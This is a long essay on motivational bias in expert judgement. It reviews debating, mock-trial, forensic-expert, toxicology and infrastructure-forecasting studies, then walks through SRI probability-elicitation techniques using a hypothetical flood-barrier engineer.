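The donation question could detect differences in values, since debaters whose politics matched the side in favour of the motion donated 0.38 of a step more toward that side's causes, about four times the effect of having to argue for it. But the online version had problems, because the question came last, was the most complicated, and was answered under looser supervision. At the two in-person tournaments, arguing a side did shift donations, by 0.28 of a step. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version of the study that covered only those two tournaments, reported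 this as a change in attitudes.

Stark and Milyavsky found the reverse pattern when 468 law students acted as lawyers for the two sides in the motorcycle case. The researchers multiplied the sums in the file by 1.5 to allow for inflation. They asked for a fair settlement "irrespective of the judge's award" to separate students' views of fairness from their predictions of the award. Among students who received no help against bias, the two sides' predictions differed by $8,172, which was barely distinguishable from chance, while their fair settlement figures differed by $16,351.

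One reason for the difference may be that a fair settlement decides how much one's own client receives, while a donation to a charity does nothing for a debating team. A fair settlement also depends on who caused the crash, so it is not purely a matter of values. The two studies show that an analyst cannot protect a probability just by asking for it separately, because being assigned a side to argue can by itself distort the factual answer. They do not show that facts are generally easier to distort than values.

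### Why people persuade themselves

The usual explanation is that people search for arguments on one side and then forget that they did. Suppose there are ten good arguments for the flood barrier and ten against, and an engineer preparing the firm's case finds six for and two against. An engineer who forgot the assignment would conclude that the case for building is three times as strong as the case against, instead of expecting a lopsided result and discounting it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise attribute the bias in the mock trials to selective evaluation of information.

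The debaters did search unevenly, and after preparing they could list almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44 percent of the effect on confidence and 58 percent of the effect on donations, but only 14 percent of the study's main finding, the effect on factual beliefs. These estimates are valid only if the arguments changed the beliefs, but someone who already leans toward a side may find more arguments for it.

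A count of the arguments people list doesn't show how much weight they give each one. In the 1993 mock trial, each side remembered more arguments in its own favour and also thought that a judge would find them stronger. Hippel and Hoeppner's participants also weighed the legal arguments in a way that favoured their own side, and this bias accounted for the whole effect that knowing their role had on how often they settled. An engineer could list as many points for the barrier as against it and still be biased, by treating one wet winter as decisive and twenty dry ones as luck.

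Spamann prefers an explanation based on coherence, in which people adjust their judgments until they fit together. A debater who has spent 15 minutes explaining why free movement was a mistake may find it natural that many British people dislike it, even if no argument mentioned a survey. That could explain why the number of arguments is so weakly related to the factual answers. It also explains why the bias can persist after the debate, since the adjusted judgments still fit together.

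The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers offer a rival explanation, that people persuade themselves in order to persuade others. People who argue for something they do not believe may give themselves away, for example by seeming nervous. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020) describes an experiment in which people bet on how well they had done in an intelligence test. Those who learned that they could earn money by convincing others of their ability became more confident. The experimenters also manipulated confidence directly and found that more confident people were more persuasive, both in what they said and in how they behaved.

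The tournaments offer a little support. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side received slightly higher scores from the adjudicators. This held even for beliefs measured before sides were assigned, so debating well cannot have caused the beliefs. But the correlation was only marginally significant, and self-deception is not needed to explain it. Someone who already thinks the facts favour a motion probably knows more good arguments for it, and would speak better anyway.

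If self-persuasion were a debating skill, the best debaters should show at least as much of it as the others. Debaters who had often reached the final rounds of tournaments showed as much bias as the rest in their confidence, which an audience might notice, but less than half as much in their factual beliefs. A debater's private opinion about a survey result is unlikely to impress an adjudicator, so bias in factual beliefs may be a by-product of preparing the case, and one that good debaters learn to avoid. Self-persuasion can therefore be a debating skill when it affects confidence and still be a by-product of preparation when it affects factual beliefs.

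### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

If the bias comes from a one-sided search, making people search the other side should reduce it. Babcock and colleagues tested this on 98 business students with the motorcycle case. After reading the file, the students in half of the pairs had to write down the weaknesses of their own side.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in predicted award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
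| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

The reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. But the remaining gap has a standard error of about $6,000, so the bias may have disappeared or may still have been as large as $15,000.

The instructions to list weaknesses also warned students that plaintiffs often receive less than they expect and defendants often pay more, which practically told each side how to change its prediction. According to Stark and Milyavsky, the instructions even stated that plaintiffs' figures were typically $20,000 higher. Yet Babcock and Loewenstein had found in earlier work that merely telling people about the bias did nothing. Those people expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. When Stark and Milyavsky removed a sentence they considered too suggestive, listing weaknesses still eliminated the gap in predictions, but the two sides'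 views of a fair settlement remained $15,684 apart.

Writing a short list of weaknesses in their own case reduced people's bias more than an hour of hearing the other side's best arguments did at the tournaments. A debater listens to an opponent in order to reply, and can pair each new argument with a reason to dismiss it. Someone who has to name a weakness in their own case must find one that they accept. No experiment has compared the two directly, and the studies differ in many other ways. But an engineer who has to write down why the barrier might be unnecessary will probably give a better estimate than one who only reads a critic's report.

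### Lawyers forecasting their own cases

Students in a classroom may not behave like professionals with clients. For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 American attorneys with a case set for trial to name the minimum result they wanted and the probability of achieving it. Those who were 86 to 100 percent confident reached their goal only 70 percent of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Charles Sturt University's *Lawyer confidence is no reliable predictor of case outcome* reports that lawyers with more years of practice were no better calibrated.

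These figures do not show that having a client caused the error, since Don Wood's respondents were also overconfident about questions in which they had no stake. Lawyers also choose many of their cases, and may take the ones they already overrate. A 2008 study of 2,000 California trials, which Stark and Milyavsky summarise, found that plaintiffs had turned down an offer better than the eventual verdict in 61 percent of cases, and defendants in 24 percent. This does not show that being on one side distorted their judgement either, because a plaintiff with a 40 percent chance of a very large award can sensibly refuse a modest offer and still end up with less six times out of ten.

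Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also tried to reduce the lawyers' overconfidence by making them consider what might go wrong, but this time the technique failed. They suggest that lawyers resist the technique more because they are more invested in real cases. Another possibility is that the lawyers' error was mostly ordinary overconfidence, which might not respond to the technique in the same way as a bias an experimenter created an hour earlier.

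A better field test would ask the lawyers on both sides of the same case for the probability that the plaintiff will win. If the plaintiff's lawyer says 0.7 and the defendant's lawyer says 0.4, we know before the verdict that at least one of them is wrong. Even a consistent gap over many cases would not separate the effect of arguing from the effect of choosing clients, unless the lawyers were assigned their cases at random, as some public defenders are.

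## Evidence from experts whose interests are at stake

Courts expect expert witnesses to give the same answer whichever side pays them. A flood engineer who advises a city has a similar duty. Most field evidence on whether experts meet this duty does not separate the effect of a stake from other differences between the two sides' experts. The evidence that best separates them comes from an experiment on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists.

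### One set of files, two employers

About twenty US states can keep sex offenders who still seem dangerous in a mental hospital after their prison sentences end, and these states rely on experts to judge the danger. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the experts' scores depend on who hires them. Real cases cannot settle this, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, because lawyers look for experts who will support them.

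The researchers offered experts two days of free training on two common risk scales in return for coming back a few weeks later to score case files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 took the training and 108 returned. A man playing an attorney then met them for 15 minutes, telling a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence. He made mildly partisan remarks, such as that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and hinted at more paid work. The experts then all scored the same real offenders' files, for which they were paid $400. Only four guessed that the job was a deception.

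The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) requires a lot of judgement from the scorer, such as whether someone is "glib". The Static-99R relies mostly on recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. The effect sizes below come from *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024), and the figures for pairs come from Pacific Standard. Each pair has one prosecution expert and one defence expert. One expert's score counts as much higher if it exceeds the other's by more than twice the scale's usual error, or about six points on the PCL-R.

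| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| How much higher the prosecution's experts scored, in standard deviations | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Pairs in which the prosecution's expert scored much higher | 29% | 18 to 20% |

With 99 experts in the analysis, each effect size has a standard error of about 0.2. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013) reports a statistically significant Static-99R difference for only one of the four offenders. This fits the other evidence that bias depends on ambiguity, because a scorer has little discretion in counting convictions.

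On the PCL-R, a scale that runs to 40, the average gap was about three points, which can matter because courts tend to treat a score of 30 or more as a sign of danger. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher in 29 percent of pairs, while normal variation would produce that gap in fewer than 3 percent. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the side because it assumes that experts disagree only as much as the scale's published error rate implies, and these experts disagreed much more. A three-point average gap and an effect size of about 0.7 imply that scores within each side had a standard deviation of a little over 4 points. With that much ordinary disagreement, about 16 percent of pairs would differ by more than six points in that direction even if the side had no effect, so working for one side roughly doubled the share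 of such pairs.

UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* notes that some experts showed no bias. The exact share who were biased is unknown because no expert scored the same offender for both sides, but the averages set a minimum for it. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, at least 22 to 33 percent of the experts would have given a different PCL-R score if they had worked for the other side. It is also possible that every expert's score shifted by about three points.

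Prior beliefs cannot explain the gap, because the experts were assigned to sides at random. But the experiment does not show which part of working for a side caused it. The experts may have wanted more work, felt loyal to a team, or been swayed by the attorney's remarks. The experiment also does not show which side was further from the truth, because no group worked for a neutral court.

The experts' own comments suggest that much of the bias was sincere. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, report that experts knew about the problem in general but often had a "blind spot" about themselves. Publicly employed experts thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, and older experts blamed younger ones. This is fairly weak evidence, because an expert who had knowingly skewed a score would be unlikely to tell the researchers.

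### Smaller experiments with mixed results

Short describes a 2016 experiment in which McAuliff and Arter gave 25 experts the transcript of a police interview with a child. Those working for the prosecution made a larger share of their statements in its favour, with an effect size of 0.84. With such a small sample, the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. Despite its title, Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* reports that the researchers think the bias is more likely when the evidence is "not blatantly flawed", since everyone criticises an obviously bad interview.

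More recently, Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how to assess witnesses for something close to a probability. Each read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court, and then the same file on a suspected case of child sexual abuse. They rated how likely the allegation was to be credible, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20 among those working for the defence, 27 for the alleged victim and 28 for the court.

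The 7-point gap between the two sides has a standard error of about 3.6, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 14 points. Otzipka and Volbert found no statistically significant difference in these ratings. They did find a significant difference in which evidence participants called most important, as the defence's experts chose more items that counted against the allegation. Participants received a voucher worth 5 or 7 euros whatever they answered, so the experiment tested the effect of a role and a one-sided letter without a financial stake.

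Sometimes the bias does not appear. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier research groups that gave mock experts the same case materials and the same letters from the two sides. Sauerland and colleagues found that the letters biased the experts, while Arbiyah and colleagues found that they did not.

### What changes in a real courtroom

The gap between opposing experts seems to be larger in real trials than in the experiment. Short summarises a 2008 study in which Murrie and colleagues compared the PCL-R scores that the two sides' experts gave the same offenders in 23 Texas trials. The prosecution's experts scored the offenders 1.03 standard deviations higher than the other side's experts did, compared with a gap of 0.55 to 0.85 in the experiment. With so few trials, the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6.

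Some of the difference may come from which experts agree to do the work. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would take death-penalty cases. Of these, 140 would work for anyone, 42 for nobody, and six only for the court. The other 18 would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. Nobody would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence. The 18 who refused the prosecution but not the defence supported the death penalty less than those who would work for anyone, by 2.0 to 3.3 points on a nine-point scale.

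Such refusals cannot account for much on their own. If lawyers picked at random from the experts willing to work for them, then by Neal's figures the defence's experts would average 3.18 on the scale and the prosecution's 3.33, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation. The gap is small because most experts would work for either side and so are in both pools.

However, lawyers can also decide which experts testify, and they do not pick at random. If three hydrologists form honest estimates with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the highest will be about 13 points above the average. A firm that consulted all three and showed the city only the highest estimate would therefore mislead the city by about 13 points, although none of the hydrologists was biased.

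The trials also differ from the experiment in ways that would increase each expert's bias. In a real case, an expert may spend weeks with one side's lawyers and receive different documents from those given to the opposing expert. So subtracting the experiment's gap from the trials' gap would not isolate the effect of selection.

Short reports that Adams and Jung (2020) collected 261 Canadian sentencing decisions in sexual assault cases and scored the offenders on the Static-99R themselves, as an outside benchmark for the experts' scores. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher scores than the researchers did. The defence's experts tended to give lower ones, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Courts may not correct for such errors. Short also describes a survey in which 77 percent of 75 Canadian judges accepted everything in an expert's risk report.

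### Toxicologists and their employers

Comparisons by employer are weaker evidence than trials, because people choose where to work. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, reports a survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology, first published in full in 1992. Those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than their colleagues elsewhere did. In 1993, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated much of the survey with 150 Canadian toxicologists for *Intuitive Toxicology II*. Both surveys asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals is enough to be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans.

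| Percentage who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (US) | 22.0 | 48.9 | 52.7 |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (Canada) | 42.1 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Animals' reactions reliably predict human reactions (Canada) | 68.2 | 71.7 | 68.4 |

The 16-point Canadian gap between industry and universities has a standard error of about 10 points, so it could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the American gap. A British survey, *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, also found that toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in universities.

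The last row of the table makes the result more suspicious. Toxicologists in industry generally trusted animal tests about as much as others did, but they trusted them less when a test found cancer. In the American survey, they were somewhat more confident than others about animal tests in general. This looks like the uneven checking of evidence that often accompanies motivated reasoning.

But a difference in prior belief could produce the same pattern, if industry toxicologists have tested many products and seen few of them harm anyone. Slovic and colleagues warn that affiliation was correlated with other differences in experience. For example, industry toxicologists had worked more with human subjects and product testing, and university toxicologists had done more research.

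Beliefs with no obvious link to an employer also affected technical judgments. Slovic and colleagues showed the Canadian toxicologists a table of results from four studies of an unnamed chemical in rats and mice. Those who thought nuclear power posed a high risk to society were more likely to read the results as evidence of cancer. The results were open to different interpretations, since only eight people matched the official panel's verdict on all four studies.

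These surveys therefore show that industry's toxicologists differed from others, but not that their salaries caused the difference. A better test would ask them about two similar chemicals, one that their own company sells and one that only a rival sells. Toxicologists who believe that chemicals are generally safe would be equally relaxed about both, while those influenced by loyalty to their company would judge its own product more favourably.

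### Nuclear costs, where the bias ran the other way

*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three surveys in which 67 American and European experts estimated the cost of building several types of reactor in 2030. After adjustment for the type of reactor, the experts' region and the research budget, experts from the nuclear industry, who might be expected to understate costs, gave estimates about 32 percent higher than academics did. Experts in public institutions gave estimates 14 percent higher than academics did.

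Anadón and colleagues think that industry experts are more likely to consider rising costs for labour, materials, licensing and permits than academics, who are more detached from them. Experts in the United States also expected costs about 22 percent lower than Europeans did, possibly because Europe had built reactors more recently and had seen them run over budget. If so, the people closest to construction were probably more accurate, although they also had more to gain from a nuclear programme.

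The academics had a stake too. The surveys asked how much costs would fall under larger public research budgets, and Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues note in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies* that governments can use such answers to plan research programmes. A professor who predicts that research will make reactors cheap is making a case for research grants, and an industry expert who predicts high costs may be making a case for subsidies. Analysts cannot tell from the data whether the experts' answers differed because of these motives or because of differences in knowledge, and an analyst who knew only the experts' employers could have argued for a bias in either direction.

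The size of the difference is less certain than it looks. The 393 estimates came from 67 experts, and estimates from the same person are not independent. *Expert judgements about RD&D and the future of nuclear energy* describes the surveys that supplied most of these data. Only 14 of the 60 experts in those surveys worked in the private sector or had significant experience in it, and ten of those 14 were American.

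### Values without an employer

Experts' judgments can also vary with their values when they have no financial incentive to disagree. In *Expert Judgment and Uncertainty Regarding the Protection of Imperiled Species*, Heeren and colleagues (2017) asked scientists whether grizzly bears around Yellowstone should keep their legal protection. Scientists who saw greater threats to the bears were more likely to favour protection, but that link disappeared once the researchers controlled for the scientists' values about human use of wildlife and what they expected their peers to recommend.

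This was a survey of existing opinions, so it cannot show that values changed anyone's assessment of the threats. A recommendation to protect a species should also depend on how much extinction risk is acceptable, which is why analysts ask experts for probabilities instead of recommendations.

### Costs and passengers

Infrastructure provides the largest record of forecasts by people who want a project to go ahead. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine out of ten cost more than estimated. Adjusted for inflation, the average overrun was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. A 2005 study of 210 projects by the same researchers found that new railways carried on average about half the forecast number of passengers.

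Newer data cover many more kinds of project. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, draws on more than 16,000 projects, of which only 8.5 percent met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun was 39 percent for rail and 16 percent for roads.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued in 2002 that the main cause of cost overruns was strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters knowingly understate costs to get their projects approved. They reasoned that honest forecasters would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimated them, and that their errors would shrink as they learned, but the overruns had not fallen in 70 years. The planning scholar Martin Wachs also interviewed forecasters who described superiors telling them to change their figures until a project looked worthwhile. These interviews establish that misreporting happens, but they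 cannot show how much of a 45 percent overrun it explains.

Sincere optimism could also produce errors that are mostly in one direction, as it does among the software developers whom Montibeller and von Winterfeldt mention. These errors need not shrink over time, because the people planning a city's first metro have often never planned one before, and many will have retired before the final cost is known.

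Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls*, showed that selection could produce the pattern even if every forecast were unbiased. Suppose three possible rail lines would each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate each cost with a standard deviation of $20 million. If the city builds the line with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about $83 million, so the typical overrun will be about 20 percent. The estimates for the two rejected lines will be too high on average, but nobody will find out because those lines won't be built. Selection would keep causing overruns for as long as cities chose projects this way, so the lack of improvement over 70 years is not evidence against this explanation.

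Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*, object to how Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns. They point out that projects often change after the decision to build, and that overruns are much smaller when measured from the signing of the contract. If a city approves a line with eight stations and later adds two, the extra cost is not evidence that the engineers misjudged the original line. But the city relied on the early estimate when it approved the line. If lines nearly always gain stations, a forecaster who leaves this out will mislead the city, even if every figure for the original eight stations is correct.

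Some of the variation is hard to explain by lying alone. A promoter of a new road would want to exaggerate its traffic, but in the 2005 study the traffic on new roads was on average about 10 percent higher than the forecasts. In the 2023 data, nuclear power stations overran their budgets by an average of 120 percent and solar plants by 1 percent, although developers of both want their projects approved. The difference may lie in the technology, since a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels and each nuclear station is nearly unique.

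An analyst therefore has good reason to distrust a promoter's estimate for a railway, and can correct it using the record of past projects without knowing why the errors arose. But these figures reflect misreporting, optimism, selection and changes of plan in unknown proportions, so they do not measure motivational bias. No study has randomly assigned forecasters to promote or oppose a railway.

### How large a shift to assume

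The randomised experiments are the best guide to how a stake or a role affects one expert's judgment. Two of them, the study of debating tournaments and Otzipka and Volbert's much less precise experiment, elicited something like a probability, and both found a side gap of about 7 percentage points. The forensic experiment used scores instead. If probability estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, its PCL-R effects would correspond to gaps of 8 to 13 points and its Static-99R effects to gaps of 2 to 6.

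When a question is uncertain and leaves room for judgment, it is reasonable to start by assuming a gap of 7 to 13 percentage points between the two sides. If both sides move equally far from a neutral answer, each expert with a stake is off by about 4 to 6 points. Correcting for this would lower the flood engineer's 0.45 to between 0.39 and 0.41, a range that includes the city's threshold of 0.4.

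The correction should be larger if an interested party chose the expert, because the city then has to allow for that choice as well as for the job's effect on the expert's judgment. The Texas trials are therefore the better comparison. Their gap of about one standard deviation would be roughly 15 points, or 8 for each side, which would reduce 0.45 to 0.37. The plausible range for that gap, from 0.4 to 1.6 standard deviations, would put the corrected figure between 0.33 and 0.42.

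Both corrections depend on stakes of a particular size. The forensic experts earned $400 and the German participants a few euros, and none of these experiments varied how much the experts could gain from the decision. A contract worth $40 million might cause a much larger shift, particularly if the engineer is willing to lie. An analyst also needs independent grounds for the direction of the correction. Someone who had raised the nuclear industry's cost estimates to correct for supposed optimism would have moved them further from the academics' estimates.

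The city should therefore treat the engineer's estimate of 0.45 as too close to the threshold to settle the decision, and consult a hydrologist with no stake in the barrier before spending $40 million. An estimate of 0.60 from the engineer would stay above the threshold after any of these corrections.

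## Interview techniques that analysts use against the bias

The engineer who puts the chance of a flood at 0.45 may know the river better than anyone else the city could ask. An analyst who needs that knowledge can still choose how to ask for it. One influential method is an interview that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed in the 1970s. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein described it in 1975, and *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) sets it out in full with sample questions. The decision analyst Merkhofer refined it in 1987.

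The interview has five stages. The analyst first explains the task and checks whether the expert has a stake in the decision (motivating), then defines exactly what the question is about (structuring). Next, the analyst brings out what the expert knows, including facts the expert might overlook (conditioning). The analyst asks for probabilities only after these three stages (encoding), and finally checks that the expert stands by them (verifying). The interview usually takes 30 to 90 minutes, and in about half of cases the first three stages take longer than the encoding.

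The engineer in the earlier example would have believed the probability was 0.30 without the contract, now believes it is 0.38, and says it is 0.45, which is above the city's threshold of 0.4. The changes at each step below are invented illustrations, not estimates of how well the techniques work.

### Asking what the expert stands to gain

The analyst begins by openly discussing what the expert could gain or lose from the answer and how other people might misuse it. In one of Staël von Holstein and Matheson's sample answers, a manager admits to always forecasting high costs because coming in under budget looks good at promotion time. The manager is treating the forecast as a commitment that someone can be blamed for missing, rather than as a statement of what will probably happen. The analyst can explain that giving a probability doesn't commit anyone to anything, and if necessary ask the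 decision-maker to confirm this.

In the manual's longest example, based on a real interview, a marketing man called Ed Smallcastle has to estimate the sales of a new machine. Ed has a reason to estimate high, because he wants the company to approve the machine, but also a reason to estimate low, because he is proud of beating his sales forecasts every year. The interviewer asks him to imagine that he has been promoted to another part of the company and can only watch what happens.

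The flood engineer explains that 0.45 comes from the firm's tender. The firm rounded the risk up so that nobody could later accuse it of designing too small a barrier. The analyst replies that the city wants a forecast and will not hold the firm to it, and the engineer lowers the number to 0.42.

This conversation can stop misreporting that comes from a fear of blame, because it removes the reason for it. But an engineer who is lying to win the contract still has a reason to lie, and one who sincerely believes 0.45 has no lie to admit. In Spamann's mock hearings, a reminder to answer as a neutral observer made little difference. Staël von Holstein and Matheson accept that the conversation may fail. The analyst can then try to arrange the questions so that the expert cannot tell which answers would help them, and may have to disqualify the expert if that fails too.

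To win the expert's cooperation, they suggest explaining why each quantity matters to the decision, which makes motivational bias harder to counter. At the end of Ed's interview, just before he is due to discuss his estimate with colleagues, the interviewer tells him that the decision mainly depends on whether sales will be nearer to 400 or 1,000. Anyone who wanted the machine approved would then know which numbers to argue about.

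### Defining the event and removing loaded words

An unclear question lets a biased expert count borderline cases however suits them. The SRI analysts therefore ask whether a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails this test because the clairvoyant would need to know which wheat, on what date and at which exchange.

"A severe flood" fails it too. The analyst and the engineer agree to define it as the river rising above 5 metres at the town bridge at any time in the next fifty years. The firm's tender had counted floods from 4.95 metres, where the water reaches a footpath. Correcting this lowers the engineer's answer from 0.42 to 0.40.

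The city originally asked how likely it was that a catastrophic flood would devastate the unprotected town, and the analyst also rewords this question. "Catastrophic" and "devastate" can provoke fear, and "unprotected" brings the barrier to mind. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend avoiding loaded descriptions of consequences when emotion might influence a judgment. The engineer, who was already thinking in metres, still says 0.40. The wording might affect a frightened householder more, since their bias is sincere and emotional, but it won't change the answer of someone who has already decided what number to give.

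The new question should still ask for a probability, because a yes-or-no forecast would invite the hunches that Park and colleagues found.

### Explaining the opposite outcome

In a counterfactual question, the analyst asks the expert to suppose that something happened and explain why. Here the analyst says: "It is fifty years from now, and the river never rose above 5 metres. What happened?" The engineer replies that most winters were as dry as the last twenty, and that the operators of the upstream reservoir learned to empty it before storms. The case that the engineer had prepared for the firm did not include these explanations. The engineer's credence falls from 0.38 to 0.34, and the stated probability from 0.40 to 0.37.

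Staël von Holstein and Matheson use this technique because people find it fairly easy to explain an outcome once they are told, even hypothetically, that it happened. They meant it mainly for errors that people make even without a stake in the decision, such as staying too close to the first number that comes to mind. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also recommend it for people who want to confirm what they already believe.

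Counterfactuals can reduce self-persuasion and wishful thinking if the bias comes from a one-sided search for reasons. They are less likely to help an engineer who already knows the reasons on both sides but gives too much weight to the wet winters. They also don't prevent lying, because a liar can describe fifty dry years in convincing detail and then repeat the same probability of 0.45.

The analyst should also ask the engineer to explain how the river could have risen to 6 metres. Asking only why there was no flood could push an unbiased expert's estimate too low.

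### Bets that nobody pays

SRI's favourite tool for the encoding stage is a probability wheel, a disk with adjustable orange and blue sectors. The analyst asks whether the engineer would rather win $100 if the river passes 5 metres or if a spin lands on orange. The engineer chooses the river when the wheel is 10 percent orange, and the wheel when it is 80 percent orange. The analyst adjusts the sectors until the engineer finds it hard to choose, which happens at 37 percent orange.

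The analyst then asks about other water levels in no particular order and plots the answers where the engineer cannot see them. This makes it harder for the engineer to fit new answers to earlier ones. An engineer who is lying may slip and give the river a higher probability of passing 5.5 metres than of passing 5, but can avoid this by working out each answer as if the river were 20 centimetres higher.

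Suppose the engineer's answers fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.91 metres and a median of 4.70 metres, which means that the highest level is equally likely to be above or below 4.70. The analyst tests the median with a second kind of bet:

1. The analyst offers an imaginary $1,000 if the highest level is above 4.70 metres, or the same prize if it is below. The engineer prefers "below", so 4.70 cannot be the engineer's real median.
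2. The analyst lowers the dividing line to 4.55 metres. Now the engineer prefers "above".
3. At 4.62 metres the engineer has no preference, and this becomes the new median.

If the spread stays the same, moving the median from 4.70 to 4.62 metres lowers the stated probability of passing 5 metres from 0.37 to 0.34, which matches the engineer's credence.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most experts strongly prefer one side of their own median when an analyst offers them this choice, and that the analyst can then easily convince them to move the median. The bet works on people who have given a number without checking it against what they believe, perhaps because they began with the firm's figure. It does not stop deliberate misreporting, because nobody will pay the $1,000 and an engineer who wants to protect the contract can claim to have no preference at 4.70.

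Someone who sincerely believes a mistaken probability will still pass the betting test. Suppose an engineer believes the probability of a flood is 0.45, and the analyst offers an imaginary bet that wins $60 if there is a flood and loses $45 if there is not. The engineer expects to gain $2.25 on average and accepts. If the true probability is 0.30, the bet loses $13.50 on average, but playing it for real money would not correct the engineer's belief.

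### Splitting the question into parts

In decomposition, the analyst asks for the probabilities of several smaller events and calculates the answer from them. Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend it for rare events, because people find very small probabilities hard to judge. It may also reduce motivational bias if the expert cannot see how each part affects the decision.

Suppose a flood above 5 metres requires that the largest storm of the next fifty years brings at least 150 millimetres of rain, that the reservoir is too full to hold the water back, and that the ground is already soaked. The engineer gives these events probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, each on the assumption that the ones before it have happened. Multiplying them gives

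0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.34,

which agrees with the result of the bets. But this agreement is no proof of honesty, because each part obviously makes a flood more likely. An engineer who wanted to reach 0.45 could raise every answer by a tenth, to 0.88, 0.66 and 0.77, and none of them would look unreasonable. Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise choosing parts that do not share a source of error, and a stake in the barrier is a source of error that all three parts share.

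The analyst therefore replaces the question about the reservoir with one about when the largest storm will come. The engineer thinks autumn and winter are equally likely. The operators' records, which the engineer has not seen, show that the reservoir is too full 30 percent of the time in autumn and 70 percent in winter. The average probability that the reservoir is too full is then 0.5 instead of the engineer's 0.6, and the probability of a flood becomes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. After seeing both results, the engineer suggests 0.31.

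This kind of decomposition can counter all three routes to bias, because the engineer no longer supplies the number that the stake could distort. Even the engineer who raised every answer by a tenth would now get only 0.88 × 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.34. However, the method works only if the engineer does not know how full the reservoir is in each season, and many flood engineers would know. The calculation can also be wrong, because the largest storms may come after weeks of rain, when the reservoir is fuller than usual for the season. In that case, 0.5 is too low.

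### Reasons that others will read

In the verifying stage, the analyst shows the engineer the finished curve and asks whether they would base their own bets on it. The analyst can also make the engineer accountable by asking for written reasons that other people will examine. Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend taking extensive notes throughout the interview, because an expert who knows others may review the notes has a reason to present both sides.

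The city tells the engineer that its own hydrologist will read the reasons. When asked to justify 0.31, the engineer writes that long wet spells fill the reservoir before the largest storms, and raises the middle probability from 0.5 to 0.57. This makes the answer 0.8 × 0.57 × 0.7 = 0.32. The new answer slightly favours the barrier, but the hydrologist can check the claim about wet spells against the records.

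Accountability can discourage misreporting if whoever reads the notes knows enough to spot a weak reason. It may also reduce self-persuasion if the engineer has to think about objections before settling on a number. But if the firm's director will also see the notes, the engineer has a reason to defend the firm's figure. Opposing experts in the Texas trials knew the other side could cross-examine them, and their scores still differed widely, which suggests that accountability is not enough by itself.

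### What experiments have tested

Some experimental evidence supports the bet on the median, but it comes only from people with no stake in a decision. Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Best Practices to Reduce the Overconfidence Bias in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, asked 110 students in Turin to estimate ten quantities, such as the area of Italy, and promised 100 euros to the most accurate. The students later said which side of their median they would bet on, and moved the median if they preferred one side. Ferretti and colleagues call this procedure "quite effective" at correcting the median. But every student answered the betting question, so the experiment cannot show whether the bet helped more than asking people to think again.

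The same experiment tested two ways to widen ranges that were too narrow. Some students had to explain how the true value could fall outside their range. Others considered an imaginary bet in which they would lose 100 euros if the true value was below their lowest estimate and win 1 euro otherwise. A risk-neutral person should refuse this bet if they think the chance of losing is above 1 in 101, and students who refused had to lower their estimate. Both methods had only a small effect. *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* (2023) reports two more experiments in which bets and such explanations again did little to widen people's ranges. Automatically stretching each range and then asking for the probabilities again worked better.

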